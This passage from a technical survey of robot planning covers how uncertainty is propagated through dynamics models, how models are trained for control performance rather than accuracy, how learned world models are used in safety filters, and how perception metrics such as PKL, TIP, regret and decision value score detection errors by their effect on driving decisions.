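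The planner can assign each particle one network for the whole rollout or a new one at every step. Suppose five networks predict decelerations of 5.4, 5.7, 6.0, 6.3 and 6.6 m/s² for the braking car. If the car brakes at 20 m, only the 5.4 network predicts a crash, so keeping the networks fixed gives a 20% chance of collision. Switching networks at random every 0.1 s averages out their differences during the stop, and the chance falls below 1 in 1,000. Keeping the networks fixed is right if they disagree because the road's slipperiness is unknown, since it will not change from step to step.

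PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) uses moment matching to predict future states without sampling. Its dynamics model is a Gaussian process, whose predicted variance grows with distance from the training data. Given an exact state and action, the model predicts a Gaussian next state. After the first step the input is itself a distribution, so PILCO approximates the distribution of the next state with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, which can be computed exactly for common choices of Gaussian process. Repeating this gives a Gaussian for every future step, from which PILCO computes the expected cost and its derivatives with respect to the controller's parameters. A single Gaussian fits badly if an object may tip either left or right. The method also treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, which is the averaging mistake in the braking example. Standard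 Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets because training time grows with the cube of the number of examples.

Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2026), in *Terminal Matters*, use linearised covariances instead, so that a planner can search over thousands of motions. Their network predicts the average movement Δx from a push and a variance for each coordinate, which forms a diagonal matrix Q. The covariance after the push is

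P′ = APAᵀ + Q,

where P is now the covariance of the object's position and orientation before the push. The matrix A, computed from Δx, re-expresses that covariance relative to the object's new position and orientation. Zhong and colleagues convert the final covariance into a limit on the chance of missing the goal. If the goal is a ball of radius r around g, and the predicted final state has mean x and covariance P, then

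P(success) ≥ 1 − (‖x − g‖² + trace P)/r².

The bound follows from Markov's inequality, since the numerator is the mean squared distance from the goal's centre. For a flat goal 5 cm in radius, a mean 1 cm from the centre and a standard deviation of 2 cm on each axis, the lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal is 64%, while the actual probability for a Gaussian is about 94%. The bound is too loose to estimate the probability of failure, but it lets the planner keep improving a plan that is already predicted to reach the goal. For example, the planner may choose a longer path that pushes the object from a more stable side.

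Zhong and colleagues trained the model on up to 1,000 random pushes per object and tested it on a real robot, with 20 problems for each of two objects. Existing planners that tracked uncertainty but had no cost for the final state succeeded in 60% to 65% of attempts with a cracker box and 45% with a toy truck. A version of the new planner that penalised only the distance to the goal and ignored uncertainty reached 90% and 60%, so much of the improvement seems to come from penalising a poor final position. The learned variance mainly describes how much the results of repeated pushes vary, not the uncertainty caused by limited training data, so it may be too small for a push unlike any in the data. With fewer than about 400 training pushes, a rival method that avoided actions with high uncertainty of this second kind worked best.

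### When accuracy and performance come apart

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more accurate dynamics models lead to better control. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded next states, while the controller maximises reward, and they called this difference objective mismatch. They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of the "half cheetah", a simulated running robot. Higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, with many exceptions, but they found no clear trend on data covering the whole state space. This fits the formula for the value error, which gives no weight to states the robot never visits.

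In one experiment, researchers took an accurate cart model, with which the controller earned a reward of 176, and deliberately made it fail. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while penalising any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, but the likelihood on data from the controller's own runs improved slightly. The planned control commands changed little except at one peak. The attack shows that a controller can perform badly even with an accurate model. Ordinary training does not search for such models, so the scatter among normally trained models is better evidence of how often the mismatch between likelihood and reward matters in practice.

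One remedy is to give training examples less weight the further they are from an expert's path. In experiments, this improved performance with small datasets but made results more variable with large ones. Training only on points very close to the path also hurt performance, because the model had no information about what happens after a small deviation. The method requires knowing the best path in advance, which a robot learning a new task doesn't.

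### Training the model for the task

In *Goal-Driven Dynamics Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2017), Bansal and others chose the parameters of a linear dynamics model by controller performance instead of prediction accuracy. For each set of parameters, they computed the best controller for the model, ran it on the real system and recorded the control cost. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where few trials are practical, used the recorded costs to suggest the next parameters. The final model may predict poorly and still produce a good controller. But each trial requires running the robot, so the method suits models with few parameters.

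Value-aware model learning uses recorded data instead. Farahmand and others (2017) train the model to reduce

[Σ (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V(s′)]²,

where the sum is over next states s′. The expression in the brackets is one entry of the model-error factor in the value formula, so a confusion between two equally good states has no penalty. The true V is unknown, since it depends on the dynamics the robot is trying to learn. The 2017 method minimises the loss for the worst V in a chosen family, and a version that Farahmand published in 2018 uses the current estimate of V and updates it as training goes on. A poor early estimate can then direct the model towards the wrong distinctions.

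Grimm, Barreto and others (2020) expressed the same idea as value equivalence. Two models are equivalent for a chosen set of decision rules and value functions if they predict the same value after one step for every combination of the two. A small network can then ignore details that don't affect value, such as the pattern of leaves beside a road. Wei and colleagues found this to be the most common approach among the 46 papers they surveyed.

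*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and others, 2022) keeps the likelihood but changes its weights. One weighting comes from a network that learns how much attention the car's controller pays to each nearby road user. The other measures how much the car's commands change when a road user's recorded path replaces the predicted one. Both make the forecaster learn most from the road users whose movements affect the car, without requiring a differentiable planner.

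The main objection to all these methods is that a model fitted to one task may be useless for the next. In the example with two next states of value 10, value-aware training does not penalize errors in their probabilities. If a new task gives one of them a value of 0, the same error of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.9 per visit. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the related point that overfitting a model to one task's data is often tolerable while the task stays the same, but not once the environment changes.

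Training for likelihood doesn't solve this by itself. Lambert and colleagues found that a model trained for accuracy on data from one controller quickly became very inaccurate elsewhere in the state space, because a robot collects most of its data near the paths it already follows. An engineer who knows the range of future tasks can require value equivalence for all of them, though each added task reduces the detail the model can leave out. Reweighting the training examples is a milder option, since every example with a nonzero weight still rewards accurate prediction. When data and network capacity are ample, training for accuracy alone is safer, because a nearly exact model works for any task. Task-based training has the strongest case when the model can't be accurate everywhere and the task is fixed.

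### Critics that judge predicted states

Long manipulation tasks often combine separately trained skills, such as pulling a box closer and then picking it up. Each skill has a critic, a learned function that estimates the skill's chance of success for a given state and action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents a planner that maximises the estimated success probability of the whole sequence, approximated by the product of the critics' outputs. For three skills with estimates of 0.9 each, the product is about 0.73. This measure is already goal-oriented because it estimates the chance of completing the task.

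Only the first critic receives the robot's actual state. The later ones score states predicted by a dynamics model, which may be unlike anything in their training data. A critic can output 0.95 for an impossible arrangement of objects, and a planner that maximises the product of the critics' outputs will favour such arrangements. Agia extends the method with estimates of uncertainty. With an ensemble of critics, for example, outputs of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 for the same predicted state would be a reason to reject the plan, even though their average is 0.72. Because this check relies on disagreement between critics, it can miss a wrong prediction that resembles their training data.

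### Safety filters built on world models

A world model is a dynamics model that works from camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a vector z, called the latent state, and a learned model predicts the next z from the present one and the action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses this to stop a robot before it causes a failure that is hard to write as an equation, such as a spill. A classifier l(z) is negative for failed states, and a safety value satisfies

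V(z) = min{l(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. Here high values are good. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does. The safety filter lets the robot carry out its planned action if V stays above a small margin, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

A safety filter that uses a learned world model inherits the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never included a forbidden zone. When the model predicted the result of driving into the zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image, so the filter rated the action as safe.

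Their method, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that predict the next latent state. The uncertainty score u is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. It is zero when the networks agree, however noisy they think the outcome is. Conformal calibration on whole recorded runs sets a threshold ε, and the filter replaces l(z) with

min{l(z), κ(ε − u)},

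where κ is a positive constant. Any transition with a score above ε counts as a failure, and the recursion for V then also keeps the robot away from states that lead to one. The calibration limits false alarms on familiar data, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 starting positions:

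| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Safety value without uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| UNISafe with total variance as the score | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Using total variance, which does not separate noise from lack of knowledge, gave slightly fewer failures but many more unfinished attempts. UNISafe intervened about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter without uncertainty, partly because it treats every unfamiliar transition as a failure, including harmless ones. In a hardware test that replayed 50 runs in which a robot arm had knocked over a Jenga tower, UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter without uncertainty.

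Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is a poor measure of error when they all make the same mistake. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied long rollouts of a widely used type of world model on four simulated control tasks. Dynamics models that predict joint positions and speeds tend to become unstable as errors build up, and the ensemble's disagreement rises. The world models instead drifted back to familiar latent states. Disagreement fell while the predicted motion moved further from the real motion, and the model overestimated the reward when the familiar states had high rewards. Disagreement was still informative about single steps. Berger and colleagues describe their plots of the drift as observations, not definitive findings.

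Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, produced a similar failure with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's score was about the same inside and outside the zone, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead use the observed prediction error, which is the distance at each step between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new image. An adaptive form of conformal prediction, with an update like the one in Lekeufack and colleagues' method, turns recent errors into a radius. The filter then finds the lowest safety value V within that radius of the next predicted state. This measures latent error by its effect on V, so a large error has little effect where V is high throughout the radius.

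One study compared four filters on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using 480 replays of recorded successes and failures. When the camera images were out of date, the new method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other three filters. UNISafe also did well when a sudden jerk threw the tomato, because this movement was unlike the training data. In a separate simulated task with a mismatched world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled before finishing.

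Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, provided that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. For a 100-step run with their simulation settings, the error exceeds the radius on at most 47% of steps with 95% probability, which is far from a guarantee of safety. The filter's interventions can also break exchangeability by taking the robot into situations that the calibration runs lack. Because the method reacts to errors it has already observed, it can help when they build up over several steps, as on the slippery patch, but not when the first wrong prediction leads straight to a crash.

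## Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

An engineer can compare perception models without driving by using a planner and recorded drives in which people have labelled the true objects. The engineer runs the planner once on the labels and once on a model's output, then measures how much the two results differ. This tests only the errors the model makes on the recordings, whereas Corso and colleagues' risk function assigns a risk to every possible error in advance. Some published metrics measure the change in the planned path, some the change in how the planner ranks its options, and some the penalty for the robot's action.

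### The change in the planned path

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a human driver would go next. Its inputs are a map and the objects around the car over the last two seconds. For each quarter of a second over about the next four seconds, it outputs a probability for every 30 cm square of ground near the car. Their metric, the planning KL-divergence or PKL, is

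PKL = Σₜ D_KL( p(xₜ | o*) ‖ p(xₜ | ô) ),

where xₜ is the car's position at future time t, o* is the labelled set of objects and ô is the detected set. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Missing a vehicle in a nearby car park therefore has no effect on PKL unless the network expects a driver to respond to that vehicle.

Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. They deleted five vehicles from each scene and found that PKL was worse when the deleted vehicles were close or fast. The dataset's standard detection score, NDS, stayed roughly the same. NDS combines a detector's precision with its average errors in properties such as position, size and heading. The worst PKL for one leading detector came from a false detection just in front of the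 car, which made the truck ahead seem to be reversing.

They also asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous, using 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed. The workers sided with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. The errors were artificial, and some workers' comments, such as one about the car running into an object, suggest that not everyone understood the task. The result is evidence that PKL matches lay opinion about danger better than NDS does, but nobody tested whether a detector with a better PKL leads to fewer crashes.

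The main weakness of PKL is that it measures how much the plan changes, not how much the change raises the expected cost. Suppose the detector misses a van. With the true objects, the network gives a 90% chance of braking and 10% of driving on, and with the detected objects it gives 50% for each. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the road is clear instead and a false alarm raises the chance of braking from 10% to 50%, the divergence is again 0.37. With the costs from the van example, 1 for braking and 100 for driving into a van, the missed van raises the expected cost by 0.4 × 99 = 39.6 and the false alarm raises it by 0.4.

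### The slope of the planner's cost

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, argue that a metric should weight catastrophic errors more heavily than harmless ones, and that it should not depend on one particular planning algorithm. They start from a planner's cost function, whose weights they learn from recorded human driving, and use its slope. If c(d) is the cost of being at distance d from an object, and the perception model's distance estimate is wrong by Δd, the error counts for

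|c′(d)| × |Δd|,

in the simplified form that Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give. The inputs are the objects' true and estimated positions and a cost function with a derivative. An error about a distant vehicle has little weight because the cost is nearly flat there.

Li and Yang object that a slope describes the cost only near the true distance. With c(d) = 1/d, an estimate of 0.9 m for an object at 1 m gets a score of 0.1, but the cost changes by 0.111. An estimate of 2.5 m for an object at 2 m gets a higher score, 0.125, although the cost changes by only 0.1. In this form, the score is also the same for equal overestimates and underestimates, even though in the braking example an overestimate leads to a crash and an underestimate to an early stop.

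### The change in the planner's preferences

Li and Yang work for an autonomous driving company whose planner chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where U(s, a) is the utility of action a in state s. Let p be the true distribution over states and q the distribution that the perception model supplies. (If the truth is known exactly, p puts all its probability on one state.) Let a* be the best action under p. For any other action a, the perception error changes the planner's preference for a* by

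D(a) = E_q[U(s, a*) − U(s, a)] − E_p[U(s, a*) − U(s, a)].

Their metric, TIP, is the lowest D(a) over all the actions the planner considers with either input. It is zero at best and negative when the error makes some alternative look better than it should.

In one example, a car 2 m wide approaches a traffic cone. The cone is 2 to 3 m left of the car's centre line, so the car can drive on safely, but the perception model places it 0 to 1 m left, in the car's path. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5, and driving past the cone 0. The expected utility of driving on minus that of braking is 5 under the true distribution and −5 under the perceived one, so TIP is −10. If the model had instead placed the cone 2 to 3 m to the right, the position error would have been larger, but TIP would be zero because both actions would keep their true expected utilities.

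TIP differs from the excess cost. In the example, the car brakes needlessly and loses 5, which is half the magnitude of TIP. If the model had instead given a 40% chance that the cone was in the way, driving on would have had an expected utility of −4, still better than braking. The car would have driven on and lost nothing, but TIP would have been −4.

The size of TIP is an upper limit on the loss. Let a′ be the action the planner chooses under q. Since a′ looks at least as good as a* under q, the first term of D(a′) is zero or negative. The size of the second term is the expected utility that the car loses by taking a′ instead of a*. D(a′) is therefore at least that far below zero, and TIP is no higher than D(a′). A TIP near zero means that the error did little harm by the planner's own utility function, but a very negative TIP may mean only that the planner came closer to a bad choice.

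Li and Yang consider this sensitivity an advantage because comparing only the final paths misses cases where false objects on both sides leave the car's path unchanged but drastically change the planner's costs. In one recorded scene, a false vehicle appeared just ahead while the car was already moving slowly. The two planned paths were nearly the same, so PKL was close to zero, but the false vehicle made the car brake far more abruptly, and TIP was −115.

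Ten human drivers compared pairs of scenes, from a collection of 258, for which TIP and another metric ranked the perception errors in opposite order. The drivers agreed with TIP over PKL 61% of the time, over a distance-weighted precision score 66% of the time, and over NDS 82% of the time. TIP's lead over PKL is modest, and the drivers, like the online workers, judged scenes rather than driving outcomes.

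Li and Yang also scored a detector after each of 15 passes through its training data. NDS tended to keep rising, but neither PKL nor TIP improved significantly after the seventh pass, probably because later training focused on distant objects, which are numerous and hard to detect but rarely affect the plan. Li and Yang suggest that stopping early may be better for driving, but they did not report a road test of the different versions.

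### Regret in hindsight

All the metrics above need a label for every object, and a perception error is the only thing that differs between the two runs. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, start from a robot's own logs instead, and look for runs in which a wrong forecast of other people's movements led to a bad action. If h is what the other people did and R(a, h) is the reward for action a, the regret of the robot's action â is

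Regret = maxₐ R(a, h) − R(â, h).

The first term is the highest reward the robot could have received if it had known h. In a hard scene, such as a car boxed in by traffic, every action may have a poor reward. If the best available reward is −8 and the robot gets −9, its regret is only 1. On an open road where the best reward is 0, the same −9 gives a regret of 9. Sorting the logs by reward would rank the two runs equally, but sorting by regret puts the open-road run first, where a better forecast could have helped more.

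Regret can be high even when the forecast was reasonable. In the van example, braking is the right decision, but 90% of the time the van turns out to be far enough away and the driver regrets the delay. Regret also includes the planner's own mistakes, because it compares the robot's action with the best possible one, not with the one the same planner would have chosen given the truth. Nakamura and colleagues rule this out by assuming the planner is optimal for its reward function. The calculation also holds h fixed, although people might have moved differently if the robot had.

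They prefer a second version, because rewards may not be comparable between scenes. In one simulated scene, the robot wrongly expects a stopped truck to drive off, changes lane and collides. In another, it swerves to avoid traffic at an intersection. The regrets are 11.4 and 11.7, so the collision ranks slightly lower. The second version converts the rewards of all the candidate actions into probabilities,

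P(a | h) = exp R(a, h) / Σ_b exp R(b, h),

where the sum runs over every candidate b, and defines regret as the highest probability minus the probability of the robot's action. The collision then has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. This form also works for planners that generate likely actions without an explicit reward. On a real wheeled robot, it was 0.31 when a wrong forecast sent the robot into a pedestrian and below 0.08 in two harmless encounters, one of which also involved a wrong forecast. But the probabilities depend on how many good candidates there are. If ten actions are equally good, none can have a probability above 0.1, so the regret can't exceed 0.1 even after a crash.

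Nakamura and colleagues applied both versions to 96 simulated drives, each 20 seconds long, and compared the 20 worst drives under each metric. The two versions of regret shared 19 drives. Average displacement error, the usual accuracy score for forecasts, shared only 7 of its 20 with them. Two random selections of 20 from 96 would share about 4, so forecast accuracy was only a little better than chance at finding the drives where forecasts had hurt performance. In one drive that only displacement error flagged, the robot kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes. A method by Farid and others, which compares the reward with the range the robot expected, flagged all 96 drives.

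They then retrained the forecaster on different selections of 20 drives, or on all 76 drives that they had not set aside for testing, and let the robot drive again in simulation:

| Drives used for retraining | Collision cost, high-regret tests | Regret, high-regret tests | Collision cost, low-regret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 | 0.41 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 | 0.67 |
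| 20 at random | 7.2 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 | 0.40 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | 0.013 | 0.49 |

Training on the high-regret drives reduced collision cost by 65%, about twice the reduction from random drives, but it reduced regret by no more than training on random drives did. Collision cost was still about three times as high as with all 76 drives, although Nakamura and colleagues call the result competitive with training on everything. Only three of the test drives were high-regret, so one unusual drive could account for much of the difference between the rows.

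### When better detection makes the decision worse

Metrics like these can show which errors matter, but an engineer also wants to know whether paying for better perception improves decisions. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, a preprint from September, test this directly. They run the same object detector on a small version of each image, usually 320 pixels across, and on a 640-pixel version, which takes more computation. They then pass each output to the same controller or planner. If ŝ_c is the estimate from the cheap setting and ŝ_f the one from the expensive setting, the decision value of the extra computation is

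V = J(s, π(ŝ_c)) − J(s, π(ŝ_f)),

where J is the loss from a single decision. V is positive when the expensive setting leads to a better decision. It equals the difference between the two excess costs, since the cost of acting on the truth cancels.

Their simplest downstream system is a braking controller. It places each detected object on the road, finds those inside a corridor 2.4 m wide, and calculates the deceleration needed to stop behind the most urgent one. It then commands the car to keep its speed, slow at 2.5 m/s², or brake hard at 6 m/s². The loss is the square of any shortfall in braking, plus 0.12 times the square of any unnecessary braking, plus small extra terms. In one nuScenes frame, the low-compute setting misses a bus that is outside the corridor, and the car correctly keeps its speed. The high-compute setting detects the bus but wrongly places it inside the corridor, so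 the car brakes hard. The unnecessary braking adds 0.12 × 6² = 4.32 to the loss and the change of command adds 0.12, so V is −4.44 even though detection improved. By comparison, failing to brake when the car needed 6 m/s² would add 36.

The table shows some of the results with positions estimated from a single camera. The last column is for an ideal selector that knows every V in advance and uses the expensive setting on at most 20% of frames.

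| Recordings and downstream system | Frames where the loss changed | Share made worse | Loss removed, every frame replaced | Loss removed, ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, braking | 2,075 of 8,008 | 34% | 52% | 62% |
| KITTI, path planning (512 to 640 pixels) | 266 of 8,008 | 54% | −1% | 5% |
| nuScenes, 85 scenes, braking | 273 of 3,376 | 40% | 16% | 28% |
| nuScenes, 850 scenes, braking | 2,893 of 34,149 | 47% | 1% | 31% |
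| nuPlan, published planner | 45 of 1,440 | 44% | 10% | 15% |

In the settings with estimated positions, including two planners on another benchmark, NAVSIM, most replacements didn't change the loss. Of those that did, 34% to 62% made it worse, depending on the setting. These percentages don't measure how much worse the loss became. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, a third of the changes in the braking loss were harmful, but the harmful changes were small, and replacing every frame still halved the total loss.

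Improvements in detection were a poor guide to V. Cong and Luong used four measures of detection improvement, including the reduction in missed objects. On nuScenes frames where both the improvement and V were nonzero, the two had opposite signs 25% to 33% of the time for the braking controller and about half the time (at most 51%) for a learned planner.

On all 850 nuScenes scenes, using the higher-compute setting on every frame removed 1.1% of the braking loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.3% to +17.4%. The sign depends on a few night scenes. Without the five most favourable and the five most unfavourable scenes, the figure is 7.7% and its interval excludes zero. The result also depends on the scoring rule, which requires the car to be able to stop behind a vehicle ahead even when that vehicle is moving. When Cong and Luong assumed instead that the vehicle ahead might brake at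 4 m/s², replacing every frame removed 7.0%, again with an interval above zero. The ideal selector's 31% reduction is more stable, with an interval from 26% to 37%, and it comes from replacing fewer than one frame in twenty, well under the 20% limit.

### Recovered objects and new false alarms

A detector given a larger image finds more real objects and also reports more that aren't there. Either kind of detection can change the controller's command if it falls in the corridor. In the 85-scene set, Cong and Luong gave every correctly detected object its true position, to separate the effect of these extra detections from errors in distance. Among frames where the larger image made braking worse, 76% had a new false alarm that the controller reacted to, and 6% had a newly found object that the car needed to brake for. Among frames where it improved braking, the figures were 29% and 62%.

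In the smaller datasets, 73% to 96% of the harm was unnecessary braking. On the 850 scenes, 60% of the harm was too little braking, which is more serious, but that share fell to 23% under the alternative rule for the vehicle ahead. Distance errors also matter. When the image went from 320 to 640 pixels, 48% of the changes for the KITTI path planner were harmful with estimated positions, compared with 3% when the real objects had their true positions.

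The confidence threshold explains little of the harm in nuScenes braking. Both settings used a threshold of 0.25, so the higher-compute setting might have needed a stricter one. When Cong and Luong raised its threshold until both settings output the same number of objects, the harmed share fell from 40% to 36% with estimated positions and rose from 36% to 38% with true ones. On KITTI, requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames, as a basic tracker might, changed the harmed shares by at most 6.8 percentage points.

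They also compared pairs of different detectors. In two tests, they swapped a detector for one that finds nearly the same share of objects. Of the frames where the swap changed the decision, 46% and 52% got worse, close to the 50% expected by chance. With three clear upgrades, 41% to 44% still got worse. A clear upgrade was therefore only slightly better than chance at improving the decisions it changed, although its average effect can still be large.

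### Why this does not contradict the value of information

In decision theory, extra information never has a negative expected value for someone who uses it optimally and pays nothing for it. If o is the new information,

E_o[ minₐ E[J(s, a) | o] ] ≤ minₐ E[J(s, a)],

because the decision maker can always ignore o and take the action they would have taken anyway. Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966 prices information by the decisions it improves in this way.

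The inequality holds for the average decision value, which can still be negative in individual cases. In the van example, there is a 10% chance that the van is too near, and a driver without further information brakes at a cost of 1. Suppose a sensor reports "near" or "far" and is wrong 5% of the time. After a "far" report, the chance that the van is near falls to 0.58%, and driving on has an expected cost of 0.58, so the driver drives on. The sensor reduces the expected cost from 1 to 0.64. But in one case in 200, the van is near and the sensor reports "far", so the cost is 100 instead of 1 and the decision value is −99.

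The average can also be negative if the decision rule is fixed. Suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. Driving on after "far" then has an expected loss of 1.2, so an optimal driver would brake whatever the sensor reported, and the sensor's value would be zero. A controller that always drives on after "far" has an overall expected loss of 1.18, which is worse than having no sensor. Cong and Luong note that their controllers are fixed in this way, and that the more resource-intensive output replaces the less intensive one instead of adding to it. A controller that received both outputs, knew how reliable each was and weighed them correctly would do at least as well on average as with the less intensive output alone.

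### Choosing frames before the result is known

The ideal selector can't run on a robot because V requires the true state and both outputs. Cong and Luong trained a model to predict V from the cheap output and used it to choose 20% of the frames in 228 nuScenes test scenes. Its choices removed 12.7% of the braking loss (confidence interval 2.1% to 30.0%), compared with 27.9% for the ideal selector. One scene accounted for 59% of the gain. The model ranked all the frames before choosing any, and when it had to decide on each frame as it arrived, with a limit per scene, the gain fell to 6.0%. Models trained in Boston did no better than random selection in Singapore, and models trained in Singapore did no better than random selection in Boston.

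The choice of training target made a clear difference. Training the same model to predict an improvement in detection, under four definitions, had effects ranging from a 0.8% reduction in the loss to a 3.3% increase. This comparison is good evidence for training on decision value, but Cong and Luong planned it only after seeing earlier results, and they had used the same test scenes in exploratory work.

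V covers one decision, with everything before and after it held fixed, so it doesn't account for later frames that correct a mistake. In a closed-loop check in the nuPlan simulator, the planner's safety loss over eight seconds changed in 70 comparisons. The direction of the change matched the sign of V in 57% of them (confidence interval 40% to 73%), so V could be no better than chance at predicting the direction, or could be right nearly three-quarters of the time.

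### A score that belongs to one planner

The main objection to these metrics is that, like other goal-oriented measures, they depend on the planner. Cong and Luong found 79 nuScenes frames where the resource-intensive setting changed the losses of both the braking controller and the learned planner. In 40 of them, it helped one and harmed the other. On nuPlan, the same detections changed the safety loss of one published planner in 45 of 1,440 cases and that of another in 5. Cong and Luong also prove that if two frames have positive value for both systems, but one frame is worth more to the first system and the other is worth more to the second, no single ranking of frames is best for both.

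They tested how well PKL and TIP carry over to other systems, using the learned planner that Philion and colleagues built for PKL for both metrics. The table shows the share of the ideal selector's gain that each measure captures when it chooses 20% of the frames, with true positions for real objects. All the measures except random choice require both outputs and the truth.

| Frames chosen by | Braking controller | Learned planner, against the recorded drive | Learned planner, against its own plan with true objects |
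|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Fewer missed objects | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Lower risk-weighted detection error | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| PKL | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| TIP | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

PKL and TIP predict changes in their own planner's output very well, but their design nearly guarantees this. They capture less than half as much when judged against what a human driver did. For the braking controller, their confidence intervals are so wide that they may be no better than random choice. The planner is also weak. Cong and Luong report that its predicted path is further from the recorded drive than a path that assumes the car keeps its current velocity.

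Ivanovic and Pavone respond to the objection by using a cost function instead of a particular planning algorithm. The score then no longer depends on how the planner searches for a path, but it still depends on the planner's objective. A cost function tuned for comfort will weight errors differently from one tuned for safety.

Li and Yang accept that the score depends on the planner. They say that an engineer should verify the planner thoroughly first, and compare scores only with others from the same planner. Theirs was driving 10,000 miles a week in cities, with an average of 111 miles between human interventions. They also give an example in which the correct score does depend on the planner. A car at 14 m/s fails to detect a stationary vehicle ahead. If the planner limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, the car needs about 30 m to stop. TIP is then worst for a missed vehicle at 30 m, because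 the car would have hit a nearer one even if it had detected it. If the planner allows 6 m/s², the car can stop in about 20 m, so detecting a vehicle at 25 m would prevent a collision that was unavoidable under the lower limit. PKL was worst for the closest vehicle in every case.

That reply is convincing for a team that has settled on a planner and wants to choose a detector for it. If the planner changes, the team can run the new one on the stored outputs and recompute the scores. The reply doesn't help someone who wants a public ranking of detectors for planners nobody has built yet. Such a ranking would need scores from several different planners, and a detector's lead would be credible only if it held for most of them. Cong and Luong recommend reporting results separately for each downstream system, and Philion and colleagues also do not want PKL to be the only score. They give the example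 of a robot taxi, which has to notice people on the pavement who might be its passengers, even though false detections there barely affect the path of a car waiting at a red light.

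## Estimating risk while the robot is running

PKL, TIP and regret all require information that is available only after a drive, such as a label for every object or a record of what other people did. A moving robot has to decide at once whether to continue, slow down, look again or stop, so it needs a substitute for this information. The substitute could be, for example, readings from a second sensor, a comparison between an earlier forecast and the present scene, or the robot's measured performance on recent runs.

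### When to intervene

An intervention is worthwhile when the expected harm it avoids is greater than its cost. Suppose that continuing has a probability p of causing harm H, and that an intervention with cost c would prevent a fraction f of that harm. The robot should intervene if

p f H > c, which is the same as p > c/(fH).

In the van example, braking has a cost of 1 and a collision has a cost of 100, so a car whose brakes always prevent the collision should brake when p is above 1%. If braking prevented only half the collisions, the threshold would be 2%. The cost c includes any danger the intervention creates, such as being hit from behind. When several interventions are possible, the best one has the largest pfH − c.

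The harm avoided also depends on how long the robot can wait. If a possible obstacle is 60 m ahead, the car loses nothing by waiting for one more frame, so even a 50% chance that the obstacle is real does not justify braking yet. A 2% chance is enough to justify braking just before the last moment when it would stop the car in time.

A planner that minimises expected cost already follows this rule. A separate monitor is useful when the planner receives only a point estimate or when the perception model's probabilities are unreliable.

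Many monitors instead raise an alarm when the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose a car will hit anything within 1 m of its path's centre line. A perception model places a trailer 8 m from that line, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and a pedestrian 1.5 m from it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. If the errors are Gaussian, the chance of a collision is 0.02% for the trailer and 4.8% for the pedestrian. The table gives the total expected loss from passing 99 such trailers and one such pedestrian, assuming that braking always prevents a collision.

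| Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never brake | 7.1 |
| Brake if the standard deviation is above 1 m | 103.8 |
| Brake if the standard deviation is above 0.2 m | 100.0 |
| Brake if the chance of a collision is above 1% | 3.3 |

With a limit of 1 m on the standard deviation, the car brakes for every trailer but not for the pedestrian, which is worse than having no monitor. No other limit would work, because the pedestrian is the object that matters and has a smaller standard deviation than the trailers.

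### Comparing the perceived scene with a plausible one

Perception failures are too frequent for a car to stop at each one. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a monitor that raises an alarm only if a failure makes the car's current plan much riskier.

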